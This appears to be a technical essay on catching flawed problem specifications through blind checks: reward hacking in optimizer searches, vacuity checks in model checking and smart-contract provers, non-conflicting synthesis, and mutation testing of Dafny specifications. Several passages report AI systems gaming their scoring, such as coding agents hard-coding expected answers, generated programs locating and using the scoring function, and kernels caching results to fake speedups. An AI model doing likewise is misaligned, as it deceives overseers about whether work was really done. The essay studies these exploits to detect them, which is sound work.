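# Detecting flaws in a problem specification without understanding the optimized solution

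## How a problem can be wrongly posed, and what a check can show

A misposed problem is one whose written form accepts or prefers solutions that the people who wrote it would reject if they understood them. Engineers, mathematicians and AI researchers run into such problems when they use an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for a high-scoring solution, such as an evolutionary algorithm, a theorem prover or an AI model that writes code. The optimizer works from a specification, which is everything that defines what counts as a solution. It can include an objective to maximize, constraints, a simulator, a set of tests or a formal statement to prove. An exploit is a solution that scores well only because the specification is wrong. AI researchers mostly call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", and they have usually caught it by looking at a solution and noticing something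 wrong. That gets harder as solutions get longer and stranger. The alternative is a blind check, a test that a person can run and interpret without understanding how the solution works.

### The solar-cell search

A flat solar panel in Boston catches barely a third of the available direct sunlight at seven on a midsummer morning, because the light arrives at a low angle. Bernardi and colleagues showed in 2012 that panels arranged in three dimensions can do better. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) tried to improve on the 2012 shapes in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They used Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites a program. Here the program outputs a list of triangular panels, and a simulator scores each version by the energy its panels would collect on one June day. The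 simulator moves the sun in six-minute steps. At each step it divides every panel into small cells, draws a line from the centre of each cell to the sun, and treats the cell as shaded if the line hits another panel.

The first searches returned structures about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The scoring did not require panels to be attached to anything, and a floating tier lets light pass underneath it at some angles. The team added a routine that starts from the triangles touching the ground, moves from one to the next through shared corners, and heavily penalizes any design with panels it cannot reach. The search then produced high scores again, this time with slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. At that scale the simulator's arithmetic failed to detect the solid surfaces, so light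 passed through them and several panels collected the same sunlight. Other designs placed panels outside the permitted box, where they were not shaded. The team prevented these designs by penalizing overlap and enforcing limits on the coordinates.

After these patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel. This was only a small improvement on the hand-designed open cube from 2012, which collected 2.24 times as much with the same area of panel.

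The score never indicated a problem. Google's coding agent Antigravity and the human expert running the search found the flaws by inspecting the winning designs and separating real improvements from violations of physics. Inspection was easier because a few dozen triangles can be viewed as a picture, and anyone can see what is wrong with an unsupported panel.

A blind check can't rely on that moment of recognition, although inspection can supply the idea for one. Once written, the connectivity routine is a blind check. It would flag a floating tier among five thousand panels, and the person reading the result wouldn't need to understand why the design collects so much light. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a cruder example. On a cloud-scheduling task, researchers reading the output of Gemini 3.5 Flash found programs that searched the running software for the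 scoring function and used it to pick their own best answer. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while legitimate ones reached at most about 0.01, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

### What was written and what was meant

Let S be the specification as written and T what its authors intended. If S rejects a design that T would accept, a good idea is lost, but nobody is misled. The harm comes when the search reaches a solution x that S accepts and T rejects. A flaw that no search reaches can stay harmless for years, but a stronger search may reach it. In a scored problem, S may also accept many sound solutions, but an optimizer returns whichever solution scores highest. The solar simulator accepted sound designs but gave the floating ones higher scores.

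T has to mean what the authors would accept once they understood the solution, not what strikes them as reasonable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to search for arrangements of optical equipment that entangle photons. The resources Krenn gave it should have allowed entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but it produced a design that reached ten. Krenn needed days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, to establish that the design was sound and that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. Someone relying on first impressions might have discarded the design.

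Calling something an exploit does not imply that the machine intended it. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simple learning algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. Training then reinforced the behaviour because it scored well.

A blind check can use knowledge of the problem. Whoever wrote the connectivity routine had to know that roof structures need support and that the simulator did not require it, which is knowledge of S and T. The check does not use any explanation of x, such as why these walls stand where they do or why this tilt beats another. Such checks are for people who may understand the problem thoroughly but do not understand the solution at all.

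### Four kinds of flaw

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into those that use a badly chosen reward and those that use a gap in the environment, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. A finer division is more useful for choosing a check: missing requirements, contradictory or empty conditions, wrong models of the world, and faulty measurements.

The floating tiers came from a missing requirement, and so did a problem in fusion research that Dharna and colleagues recount. A team working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to steady the plasma in a reactor by adjusting its magnetic coils. The network amazed the physicists by succeeding, but it did so partly by using coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. Nobody had specified that the controller should avoid straining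 the reactor, because a human engineer would have known this without being told. The controller was running on the real reactor, so even a trial on real equipment would have revealed the flaw only if someone was also monitoring the strain.

A condition can also fail for logical reasons. Suppose the solar rule had required support for every panel above the roof, but a coordinate error meant that no panel ever counted as above the roof. Every design would then satisfy the rule vacuously, because the rule would apply to no panels. A contradictory condition, by contrast, leaves no honest way to comply. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, identified nine programming problems whose tests broke the problem's own rules or accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote expected answers directly into its program on four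 of those nine problems, compared with one of the 145 ordinary problems. Nine is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In mathematics, contradictory assumptions are worse because any statement can be proved from them, and they are one source of machine-checked proofs of misstated theorems.

The slivers that let light through belong to the third kind, a wrong model of the world. Dharna and colleagues give a purer case from 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a game-playing program entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The program found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting and put out fireballs that had begun to form, which doesn't work in the real game.

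Measurements can go wrong even in the real world. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues also describe, Bird and Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm wire up transistors to produce a steady oscillation. The winning circuit earned a near-perfect score, but it was a radio receiver amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the lab, which happened to look steady over the two milliseconds that the scoring sampled. Software timing has the same weakness. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an AI-written GPU program (a "kernel") that appeared to run 18 times faster because it opened extra streams of work on the chip, which distorted the timing. The actual computation was no faster. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent speedups above 1,000 times from a kernel that stored its first answers and returned them whenever the benchmark repeated the same inputs.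 Those answers were correct, so the kernel passed the correctness tests.

### Why people use solutions they cannot follow

People often accept solutions that nobody understands, because the solutions are good and reading them is slow or hopeless. Princeton University (2025) describes AI-assisted wireless chips whose layouts are counterintuitive and outperform conventional ones. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the work, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Luo and colleagues did not allow anyone to review or edit the kernel code, and one of their kernels beat the top reported score in its contest track.

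*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians relied mainly on score curves and pictures of the results. An AI critic checked their setups for known loopholes, but exploits were still common. One program redefined what the length of a list meant. In May 2026 Google began opening a tool built on ERA and AlphaEvolve to outside scientists, so many more people will write such specifications. The announcement, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), presents the solar project as a success and does not mention the floating panels.

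Another argument for seeking out such solutions is safety. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged researchers to put more work into advanced AI that contains no model of human beings, and so has not learned what people approve of or fail to notice. Such a system would handle technical tasks like theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing. Their main concern is the independence of audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the reviewers like the result. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have put some of its effort into pleasing the reviewers, so their approval is weaker evidence that the trains will run well than if the AI knew only about transit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material with one who learns past exam papers. They also worry about bugs, because an error that flips the sign of an objective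 does more damage if the objective is about human preferences than if it is about puzzles.

The proposal makes specification harder, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. A system that cannot model its users cannot work out what they meant, and explicit objectives nearly always leave out something people care about. They write that it is unclear how to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones without modelling humans at some point. The audits also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time people reject a flawed design and debug the system, they select a little for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than when a system optimizes for approval directly. The solar team's cycle of inspecting, patching and rerunning follows the same pattern.

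Still, people can easily overestimate how much a model of humans would help. ERA runs on a language model, which presumably learned from its training text that roofs need posts, yet the search produced floating panels anyway. Writing S remains difficult even when the optimizer could have guessed T, and when it can't, we have to rely more on the checks.

### What a passed check is worth

Two numbers describe the quality of a check. The detection rate, d, is the share of exploits it flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound solutions it flags. Neither number alone is enough to judge a check by, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless.

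In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues let coding agents see most of the tests for each problem and kept back 30 percent, up to ten tests, as a held-out check, whose results never reach the optimizer during the search. On the 145 ordinary problems, Anthropic's Claude Code agent wrote 70 programs that passed every visible test. Seven of them hard-coded answers or relied on shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. The held-out tests flagged four of these seven flawed programs and two of the other 63, so d is about 57 percent and f is about 3 percent.

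If a share p of solutions are exploits before the check, the share among those that pass is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Here, passing the check lowered p from 7 in 70, or 10 percent, to 3 in 64, a little under 5 percent. When d and f are equal, passing leaves p unchanged.

Human reviewers read the programs that at least one detector had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. An exploit that every detector missed would therefore count as sound, so the true d can only be lower than 57 percent. The two false alarms were honest attempts that failed a single hidden test, perhaps by running too slowly or missing an unusual case. Flagging them is an error if the goal is to find cheats, but it may help someone who just needs a working program.

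False alarms also do more harm in some settings than in others. A score ceiling like the one on the cloud-scheduling task would reject a genuine breakthrough along with the cheats. Luo and colleagues' results show how easily that could happen. The fake speedups on one kernel exceeded 1,000 times, and a kernel for a different operation, which the researchers regard as sound, reached 1,101 times.

A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of exploit, and a check can catch one kind reliably and almost never catch another. The three flawed programs that passed the held-out tests in *EvilGenie* used a shortcut that worked because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs badly. The held-out tests came from the same collection and had the same gap. For that flaw d was close to zero, so however many other mistakes the tests would have caught, passing them was almost no evidence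 that this flaw was absent. In the solar search, too, the slivers appeared after the connectivity routine was added and still scored highly, because the routine looked for unsupported panels and did not affect how the simulator traced light.

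## Vacuity and sanity checks on formal specifications

Any roof satisfies a roof-support rule that applies to no panels. Satisfying a specification for an empty reason like this is called vacuity, and hardware engineers have had automatic checks for it since the 1990s. They needed these checks because they used model checkers, tools that take a circuit design and a formal requirement and search every state the design can reach. If the requirement fails anywhere, the tool returns a counterexample, a run of the design that violates the requirement. If it never fails, the tool reports only a pass, which gives the engineer nothing to inspect.

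Take an arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which device may use a shared connection. Its designers want it to grant every request eventually. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about events over time, they would write

G(req → F grant).

G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so a design in which nothing ever raises the request wire satisfies this requirement even if its grant circuitry is broken. The wire may be disconnected, or the engineer's model of the surrounding chip may never send requests. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) credits Beatty and Bryant (1994) with first describing the problem, under the name "antecedent failure".

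### Replacing part of the formula

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa turned the observation into a general definition. A formula that passes is vacuous in one of its parts (a "subformula") if the design would still pass with any other formula in that part's place. In the arbiter with the dead request wire, "F grant" is such a part. If it is replaced with "F explosion", the model checker still reports a pass.

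Nobody can try every replacement. For a part that occurs only once, though, a single replacement is enough, and the procedure is short:

1. Run the model checker on the original formula. If it fails, deal with the counterexample first.
2. Choose a part of the formula and count the negations that apply to it. An even number gives the part positive polarity, and an odd number gives it negative polarity.
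3. Replace a positive part with "false" and a negative part with "true".
4. Run the model checker on the altered formula. If it passes, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, keep the counterexample.

The replacement in step 3 produces the version of the formula that is hardest to satisfy, so a design that satisfies it would satisfy every other version too. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to a much wider class of formulas and showed that checking the signals individually is enough, so a formula with five signals needs roughly five extra runs.

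The arbiter's formula contains an implicit negation, because "if req then F grant" means "either not req, or F grant". The grant signal is therefore positive and the request signal negative. Replacing grant with "false" gives G(¬req), meaning that no request ever arrives. The arbiter with the dead wire satisfies this formula, so its original pass was vacuous. Replacing req with "true" gives G F grant, meaning that grants keep coming forever, regardless of requests. An arbiter that offers the connection to each device in turn satisfies this one.

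Such an arbiter may be perfectly good. A pedestrian crossing on a fixed timer works the same way, since everyone eventually gets a green light whether or not they press the button. The check correctly shows that requests make no difference, but whether they should depends on what the designers meant, which the formula doesn't record.

A signal that occurs more than once in a formula can make vacuity harder to check. The formula "p holds in every next state, or p fails in every next state" contains p once positively and once negatively, so neither "true" nor "false" is the hardest replacement for p. Gurfinkel and Chechik also show that under the early definition, adding unrelated signals to the model can change a verdict from vacuous to non-vacuous. In that definition, "any other formula" means any formula written with the available signals, so extra signals allow more replacements. They propose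 a stricter definition that avoids this problem. Checking it can take exponential time in general, but for several common classes of formula it is no harder than ordinary model checking. Because the definitions differ, two tools can give different verdicts on whether the same pass is vacuous without either having a bug.

### Interesting witnesses

If the altered formula fails, the counterexample shows that the replaced part matters. The design satisfies the original formula in every run, so this run satisfies the original but violates the altered version. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. When the grant signal is replaced, the witness is a run in which a request arrives and a grant follows. When the request signal is replaced, it is a run in which the grants eventually stop because the requests have stopped.

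Engineers usually view a run as a chart of signals over time. To read the witness, a person has to know which lines are the request and the grant, and judge whether the sequence is what they had in mind. For example, the grant might come 40,000 cycles after the request, or go to a device that is still being reset. Spotting such problems doesn't require knowing how the arbiter chooses between devices, so reading a witness is a blind check, but it does require an attentive reader who knows the arbiter's purpose well. The witness is also a single run, and it may not be typical, because the model checker picked it only for breaking the altered formula.

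### The IBM figures

Beer and colleagues reported that in the first verification runs of a new hardware design at IBM, about 20 percent of formulas typically passed vacuously. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote them as saying that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Among the formulas that passed non-vacuously, reading the interesting witness exposed a problem in about another 10 percent.

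Taken at face value, these figures imply that 20 of every 100 passing formulas would be vacuous and that witnesses would expose a problem in 8 of the other 80. The vacuity check alone would then flag 20 of the 28 known problems, or about 71 percent. This is an upper bound on its detection rate rather than an estimate, because nobody counted the problems whose witnesses looked normal.

The figures are also the tool developers' summary of their own experience. They are rounded, qualified with "typically", and given without a count of designs or formulas. They describe early runs, when a specification has had the least debugging, on circuits that human engineers designed in the 1990s. An optimizer that searches for any design the specification accepts might produce vacuous passes more often. The figures are good evidence that vacuity was common enough at IBM to justify a few extra runs of the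 model checker, but they don't support assuming a rate of 20 percent elsewhere.

The claim that vacuity "always" indicates a problem has not held up well. Shoham Ben-David, who co-wrote the original IBM work, returned to the subject with Copty and colleagues in *Vacuity in practice*. The paper notes that, according to published studies, engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. It also complains that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. It concentrates instead on "temporal antecedent failure", a narrower form of vacuity in which the triggering condition never occurs, much like the dead request wire.

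### Checking a specification before there is a solution

All of this needs a design to run the model checker on. Some checks need only the specification. They are blind in the strictest sense, because there is no solution yet to understand. They also waste no searching, because a person can run them before the optimizer starts.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, starts from three established sanity checks, including satisfiability and non-validity. A satisfiability check determines whether any behaviour meets the specification. A contradictory specification, such as "always grant and never grant", fails this check. A non-validity check determines whether any behaviour violates the specification. If none does, the specification is a tautology and rules nothing out. For example, a beginner who wants to express "once the error signal comes on, it stays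 on" might write G(error → (error U error)), where U means "until". But "error until error" is true as soon as there is an error, so the formula holds for every possible circuit, including one whose error signal comes on and then goes off.

Realizability is stronger than satisfiability because it requires a system that meets the specification whatever inputs arrive. The specification "the client never sends a request" is satisfiable, since a client might never send one, but no arbiter can realize it, because the arbiter doesn't control the client.

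To these Fisman and colleagues add inherent vacuity. Take any part of the formula and replace it with a fresh signal that may take any value at any time. If this stricter formula is equivalent to the original, that part never had any effect. Their example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

The formula is equivalent to G F grant, which requires only that grants keep coming forever, so its distinction between busy and idle periods has no effect. An engineer would be unlikely to write this on one line, but in a long specification, one engineer may write the requirement for busy periods and another the requirement for idle ones, and neither may notice the redundancy.

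Fisman and colleagues prove that a specification is inherently vacuous in this sense exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. The direction from the formula to the systems is immediate. For the other direction, suppose that every part of the formula matters in at least one system that satisfies it. Treat those systems as one large system that may start in any of them. The large system also satisfies the formula, and every part matters somewhere within it, so it doesn't satisfy the formula vacuously. Hence, if every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously, some single part matters in none of them. An engineer can therefore learn something about every possible solution by examining the formula alone. Testing for inherent vacuity is in most cases no harder than testing for satisfiability, or for realizability if the system has to respond to inputs.

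Real specifications contain a lot of vacuity. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 of a set of 17 were redundant, meaning the rest already implied them. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that vacuities were common in published specifications for automatically built controllers, and that removing them could make the construction much faster.

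Redundancy is weak evidence of a mistake, however. It sometimes comes from a typing error, such as a missing negation that turns "if idle" into a second "if busy", but engineers sometimes keep the longer version deliberately because they expect to refine the two cases separately later. Fisman and colleagues say that a vacuous specification doesn't always need changing, and that the only benefit of finding the vacuity may be a better understanding of the specification.

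They also describe a more aggressive setting that flags any part of a specification that someone could tighten without making the specification impossible to satisfy. Given "every request eventually leads to a grant of type 1 or type 2", the check flags the requirement because a system could meet it with type 1 alone. The engineer may have wanted that freedom, or may have wanted both types of grant. This is useful to know before handing the specification to an optimizer, which may well never issue a type 2 grant.

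### Rules for smart contracts

The same ideas are now a standard option in the Prover, a tool made by the company Certora that checks smart contracts against rules. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that often control money. A typical rule has "require" lines that set the starting conditions, then a call to the contract, and an "assert" line that states what must be true afterwards. The Prover searches for a counterexample, which is a case that meets the conditions but breaks the assertion.

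If a rule's conditions contradict each other, no case satisfies them, so there are no counterexamples. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example that requires both x > 2 and x < 1 before asserting something about the contract, so the rule passes whatever the contract does. According to Certora's tutorial page *Vacuity*, the Prover marks such a rule as verified by default, though the result is meaningless.

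Certora's *Checking Specifications* explains how to detect a vacuous rule by appending "assert false" to it. Since false is never true, any case that reaches this line is a counterexample, so a rule that isn't vacuous must now fail. If the Prover still can't find a counterexample, no case reaches the end of the rule, and the original rule proved nothing. For contracts on the Solana blockchain, Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* describes the opposite test, which deletes the assertions and adds a final line that any case can satisfy. The Prover then only has to determine whether it can reach that line.

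In practice, contradictions are less obvious than x > 2 and x < 1. One of Certora's example rules deposits money into a contract, transfers it to a recipient, and asserts that the recipient's balance is then positive. Both calls use the same transaction description, including the amount of money attached. The deposit function aborts if no money is attached, and the transfer function aborts if any is, so one call always aborts and the assertion is never reached. A reader would have to know how both functions treat payments to spot this, whereas "assert false" exposes it automatically.

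An optimizer could exploit the same mechanism. An AI model might write the contract while a person writes the rules. If the contract's transfer function always aborted, the contract would pass every rule that requires a transfer to complete before its assertion is reached, but the vacuity check would flag this.

Certora's basic mode runs the vacuity check and looks for invariants (conditions that should hold at all times) that hold in every conceivable state. The advanced mode also checks for assertions that are always true, assertions that are more complicated than necessary, and "require" lines that exclude nothing. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode can flag correct rules.

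The advanced mode raises false alarms because it also flags redundant conditions, which can be harmless. A rule that no case can reach is almost certainly broken, but a rule that requires x > 3 and then x > 2 is merely untidy, because the second requirement adds nothing. If x is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, the assertion "if x < 5 then x ≥ 0" may be equally harmless, or the author may have thought x could be negative and declared it as the wrong type. The tool can show that the condition "x < 5" is unnecessary, but not which explanation is right.

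The basic vacuity check is weak because it passes if just one case reaches the end of the rule. Suppose a rule about transfers contains the line "require amount == 0", left over from debugging. Zero-amount transfers reach the assertion and satisfy it, so the vacuity check passes even though the rule never tests a transfer of a nonzero amount.

### When the optimizer breaks the assumptions

Vacuity is more dangerous when software builds the solution as well as checking it. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes only the specification, and a program constructs a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy it. The controller operates in an environment it doesn't fully control, so the specification has the form "if the environment meets assumptions A, the system meets guarantees G". A controller that stops the environment from meeting A therefore satisfies the specification without having to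 meet any of G.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate this with a small maze, three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. A moving obstacle shares the maze and could make this impossible by blocking the middle permanently. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle is also a robot that keeps visiting the other two corners, so it must keep clearing the passage. One sensible strategy is for the two robots to take turns.

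The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage and stays there for good. If the obstacle goes through to the upper row, the robot drives to the lower left corner, which the obstacle has to revisit, and stays there. In both cases the obstacle can never complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the robot meets its specification without doing its own rounds. The tool worked correctly, because this strategy satisfies the formula.

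The same thing happened outside toy mazes. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) specified a controller for a Lego robot that was supposed to carry cargo between stations. During development, they obtained a controller that forced its environment to violate the assumptions. The two versions of their final specification had only 12 and 14 guarantees, but the resulting controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states, too many to read through to find this kind of flaw.

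An ordinary vacuity check would catch the maze strategy. The obstacle fails to keep visiting its corners in every run, so the whole statement would still hold if the robot's guarantee were replaced with "false". But a strategy can easily evade the check by accident. For example, a robot might take turns properly if the obstacle moves off at once, but block it otherwise. Both robots then do their rounds in one kind of run, which is an interesting witness, so the check passes.

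Requiring A and G together, instead of "if A then G", doesn't solve the problem. The obstacle might decide never to move, and no strategy for the robot can prevent that, so the specification would be unrealizable. Majumdar and colleagues add a weaker condition, which they call non-conflictingness: at every point the controller can reach, the environment must still have some way to go on and meet its assumptions. In symbols, if L is the set of runs that the controller allows, A is the set of runs that meet the assumptions, and pfx gives all the finite beginnings of a set of runs, then

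pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A).

A parked robot breaks this condition because once it settles in the passage for good, the obstacle can no longer finish its rounds. A robot that cooperates only with quick obstacles breaks it too. The condition concerns the possible continuations of a run, so an engineer can't check it by looking at single runs or enforce it by adding another line to the specification. Majumdar and colleagues had to change the synthesis algorithm. Their version handles GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that many synthesis tools use because it keeps the computation manageable. The new algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard one's. On the maze, it produces the strategy of taking turns. If no controller can meet the guarantees without blocking the environment, the algorithm establishes that, so the engineer knows the specification needs work.

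Non-conflictingness covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down, and it requires only that they remain possible to satisfy. A robot that left the obstacle just one awkward route would still comply.

Non-vacuous synthesis, a broader remedy, requires the program to produce a system that satisfies the specification and has, for each signal in the formula, at least one run in which the signal matters, called an interesting witness. Suppose an arbiter serves two clients and may never grant both at once. The smallest system that satisfies the specification alternates between the two grants and ignores the requests. With the added requirement, the program must build an arbiter whose grants depend on requests. It can then repeat the process to search for a system with even more of these witnesses.

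The method was tested on three arbiter specifications. Each test deleted some of the requirements, synthesized a system from the rest, and checked it against the full specification. After one to four rounds, all three systems satisfied even the deleted requirements. This is encouraging, but three small examples of the same kind of device are a narrow test, and some of the deletions suited the method. In one case the deleted requirements forbade unnecessary grants, which is close to what non-vacuity requires anyway. For some specifications the process never ends, because every system has a larger and less vacuous successor, so a person has to decide when to stop.

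### A specification that passes and is still wrong

Suppose the arbiter's designers forget to forbid simultaneous grants. They write

G(req1 → F grant1) ∧ G(req2 → F grant2),

and an optimizer returns a design that grants each client's request one cycle after it arrives. If both clients ask at the same moment, both get the connection and their data collide.

The specification is satisfiable, it isn't a tautology, and an arbiter can realize it. Neither line is redundant and every part affects what the specification requires, so it isn't inherently vacuous. The design also passes the vacuity check on all four signals. Replacing grant1 with "false" gives a formula that fails as soon as client 1 makes a request. Replacing req1 with "true" gives one that fails when client 1 stops making requests, because the grants stop too. The same holds for client 2. A run in which client 1 makes a request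 alone and gets its grant is a sufficient witness for the check, and an engineer who reads it sees an arbiter that responds correctly and on time. The engineer would discover the collision only if the model checker happened to pick a run in which both clients made requests together.

Vacuity checks alter what is in the formula, so they can't detect a missing requirement, which was also the cause of the floating solar panels. They can miss wrong models of the world for a similar reason. The first version of the Lego forklift's specification assumed that a lift would be complete by the controller's next step, and Maoz and Ringert made this true by having the robot wait two seconds at every step. Without the wait, the same controller ran over cargo it should already have lifted. It also began lowering cargo at a station, drove off before the fork was down, and then tried to avoid its own cargo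 as an obstacle. The formulas don't include the time a lift takes, so replacing parts of them could not have revealed the error.

Certora warns users that the vacuity check is a poor measure of how much a set of rules covers. It refers them instead to mutation testing, which makes small changes to the contract and counts how many the rules detect.

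## Mutation: measuring what a specification would notice

Certora recommends mutation testing for this purpose. The tester starts with a solution that passes and deliberately breaks something. A mutant is a copy of a program or specification with one small change, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Programmers have used mutants since the 1970s to judge test suites. If they damage a program and every test still passes, the tests weren't checking whatever they damaged.

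Mutation can change either the solution or the specification. In the first case, testers damage a copy of the solution, called a mutant, and check it against the specification. If the checker rejects the mutant, the specification is said to have "killed" it. If the checker accepts it, the mutant survives, and the specification permits a change that may matter. In the second case, testers tighten the specification and check the original solution against it. If the solution still passes, the original specification permits some behaviour that this solution never shows, and someone has to decide whether the authors meant to permit it.

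Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A correct program turns [1, 6, 7, 2] into [1, 2, 6, 7] and passes. A mutant whose input loop stops one place early returns [1, 6, 7], which is in order, so it survives. Someone who has never seen a sorting algorithm can tell that the 2 is missing, and that the specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that requirement added, the checker rejects the mutant. It also rejects a program that always returns an empty list, which satisfied the original rule.

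A tester might instead make the specification stricter by requiring each number to be strictly smaller than the next. The correct program then fails because it can't put [4, 4] in strictly increasing order, so the tester learns nothing. A program that always returns an empty list passes. A person who hears that a sorting program never outputs a repeated number has good reason to be suspicious, even without seeing the code.

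### Ten bugs in six verified systems

The incomplete sorting rule comes from *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which describes three tools for testing specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. A Dafny programmer writes preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the outputs must satisfy. The prover then tries to show that the code meets the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions.

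The simplest tool is a sanity checker that reads the specification without running the prover. It gives a strong warning if the postconditions ignore the input or don't constrain the output at all, and a weaker one if they constrain only part of the output. The sorting rule would get a strong warning because it doesn't refer to the input.

A spec-testing proof is closer to an ordinary software test. The tester picks an input and an output and tries to prove that the specification rejects the pair. For the sorting rule, the input might be [42, 1, 500] and the output [42, 500]. The proof fails, but the prover may just need help, so the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair. This second proof succeeds, which establishes the bug.

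The last tool mutates the specification by changing one operator at a time. It discards any mutant that is vacuous or no stricter than the original. (For preconditions, it looks for looser versions instead.) It then reruns the full proof with each remaining mutant and reports the ones that still pass.

Goldweber and colleagues applied the tools to 14 specifications. Eight were small examples, mostly with planted bugs. The other six belonged to real verified systems, and there they found ten bugs.

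| System | Bugs | First hint | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | Sanity checker | One routine could ignore its input, and another left part of its output free |
| Eth2.0, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Sanity checker | Part of an output was free |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Sanity checker | Encryption and decryption could each return a single zero byte |
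| QBFT, a blockchain agreement protocol | 3 | Spec-testing proofs | The attacker was too limited in one way and too powerful in another, and block creation was too loose |
| Distributed Validator, for groups of Ethereum computers | 1 | Specification mutation | The attacker could create attestations too freely |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Specification mutation | Operations could always return an error |

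The original safety proof for QBFT passed only because the bugs cancelled each other out. When the researchers gave the attacker an ability it should have had, the proof failed, and they could then construct a real violation.

The code behind the five bugs that the sanity checker found appeared to be correct. Human programmers had written sensible encryption routines even though the specification would have accepted a zero byte. Nothing in that specification would lead an optimizer to write a sensible routine.

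Mutation supplied the first hint for only two of the ten bugs, and it was the most demanding method. It needs a finished program with a complete proof, and one run on QBFT's attacker model took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers. The sanity checker, which is about 300 lines of code, found five of the bugs. Across all the specifications, 61 mutants survived, and the researchers classed 13 as false alarms. Eleven of those came from QBFT's attacker model, and some of them showed that the proof would still pass with no attackers. That is harmless in itself, since a system that is safe against attackers is also safe without them, but it made the researchers wonder whether the model restricted attackers too much. So they wrote the spec-testing proofs that exposed the bugs.

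People still had to interpret every hint. The daisy-nfsd bug took one to two hours, including the time to learn the system, and daisy-nfsd's developers already knew about it. Following up one surviving mutant took between tens of minutes and several hours, and a full set of spec-testing proofs for the larger systems took days. Most of this time went into understanding each system well enough to tell whether the behaviour was intended.

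### Sorting the survivors

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) instead introduces faults into the programs. It makes 40 kinds of change, ten of them derived from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. It produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. On average, a program's specification killed 82 percent of its mutants, excluding those that were invalid or timed out.

The researchers couldn't read all the survivors, so they picked 24 files at random and read the 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions. This took one person eight hours. Of these survivors, 77 pointed to real weaknesses, all in the same five programs. One of these programs should return every element that two lists share. Its specification requires every returned element to be in both lists, but doesn't require the program to return all the shared elements. If a mutation deletes the step that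 adds elements, the program returns an empty list and still passes. Another program should insert a value into a search tree. Its specification requires the result to be a valid tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that does nothing would pass.

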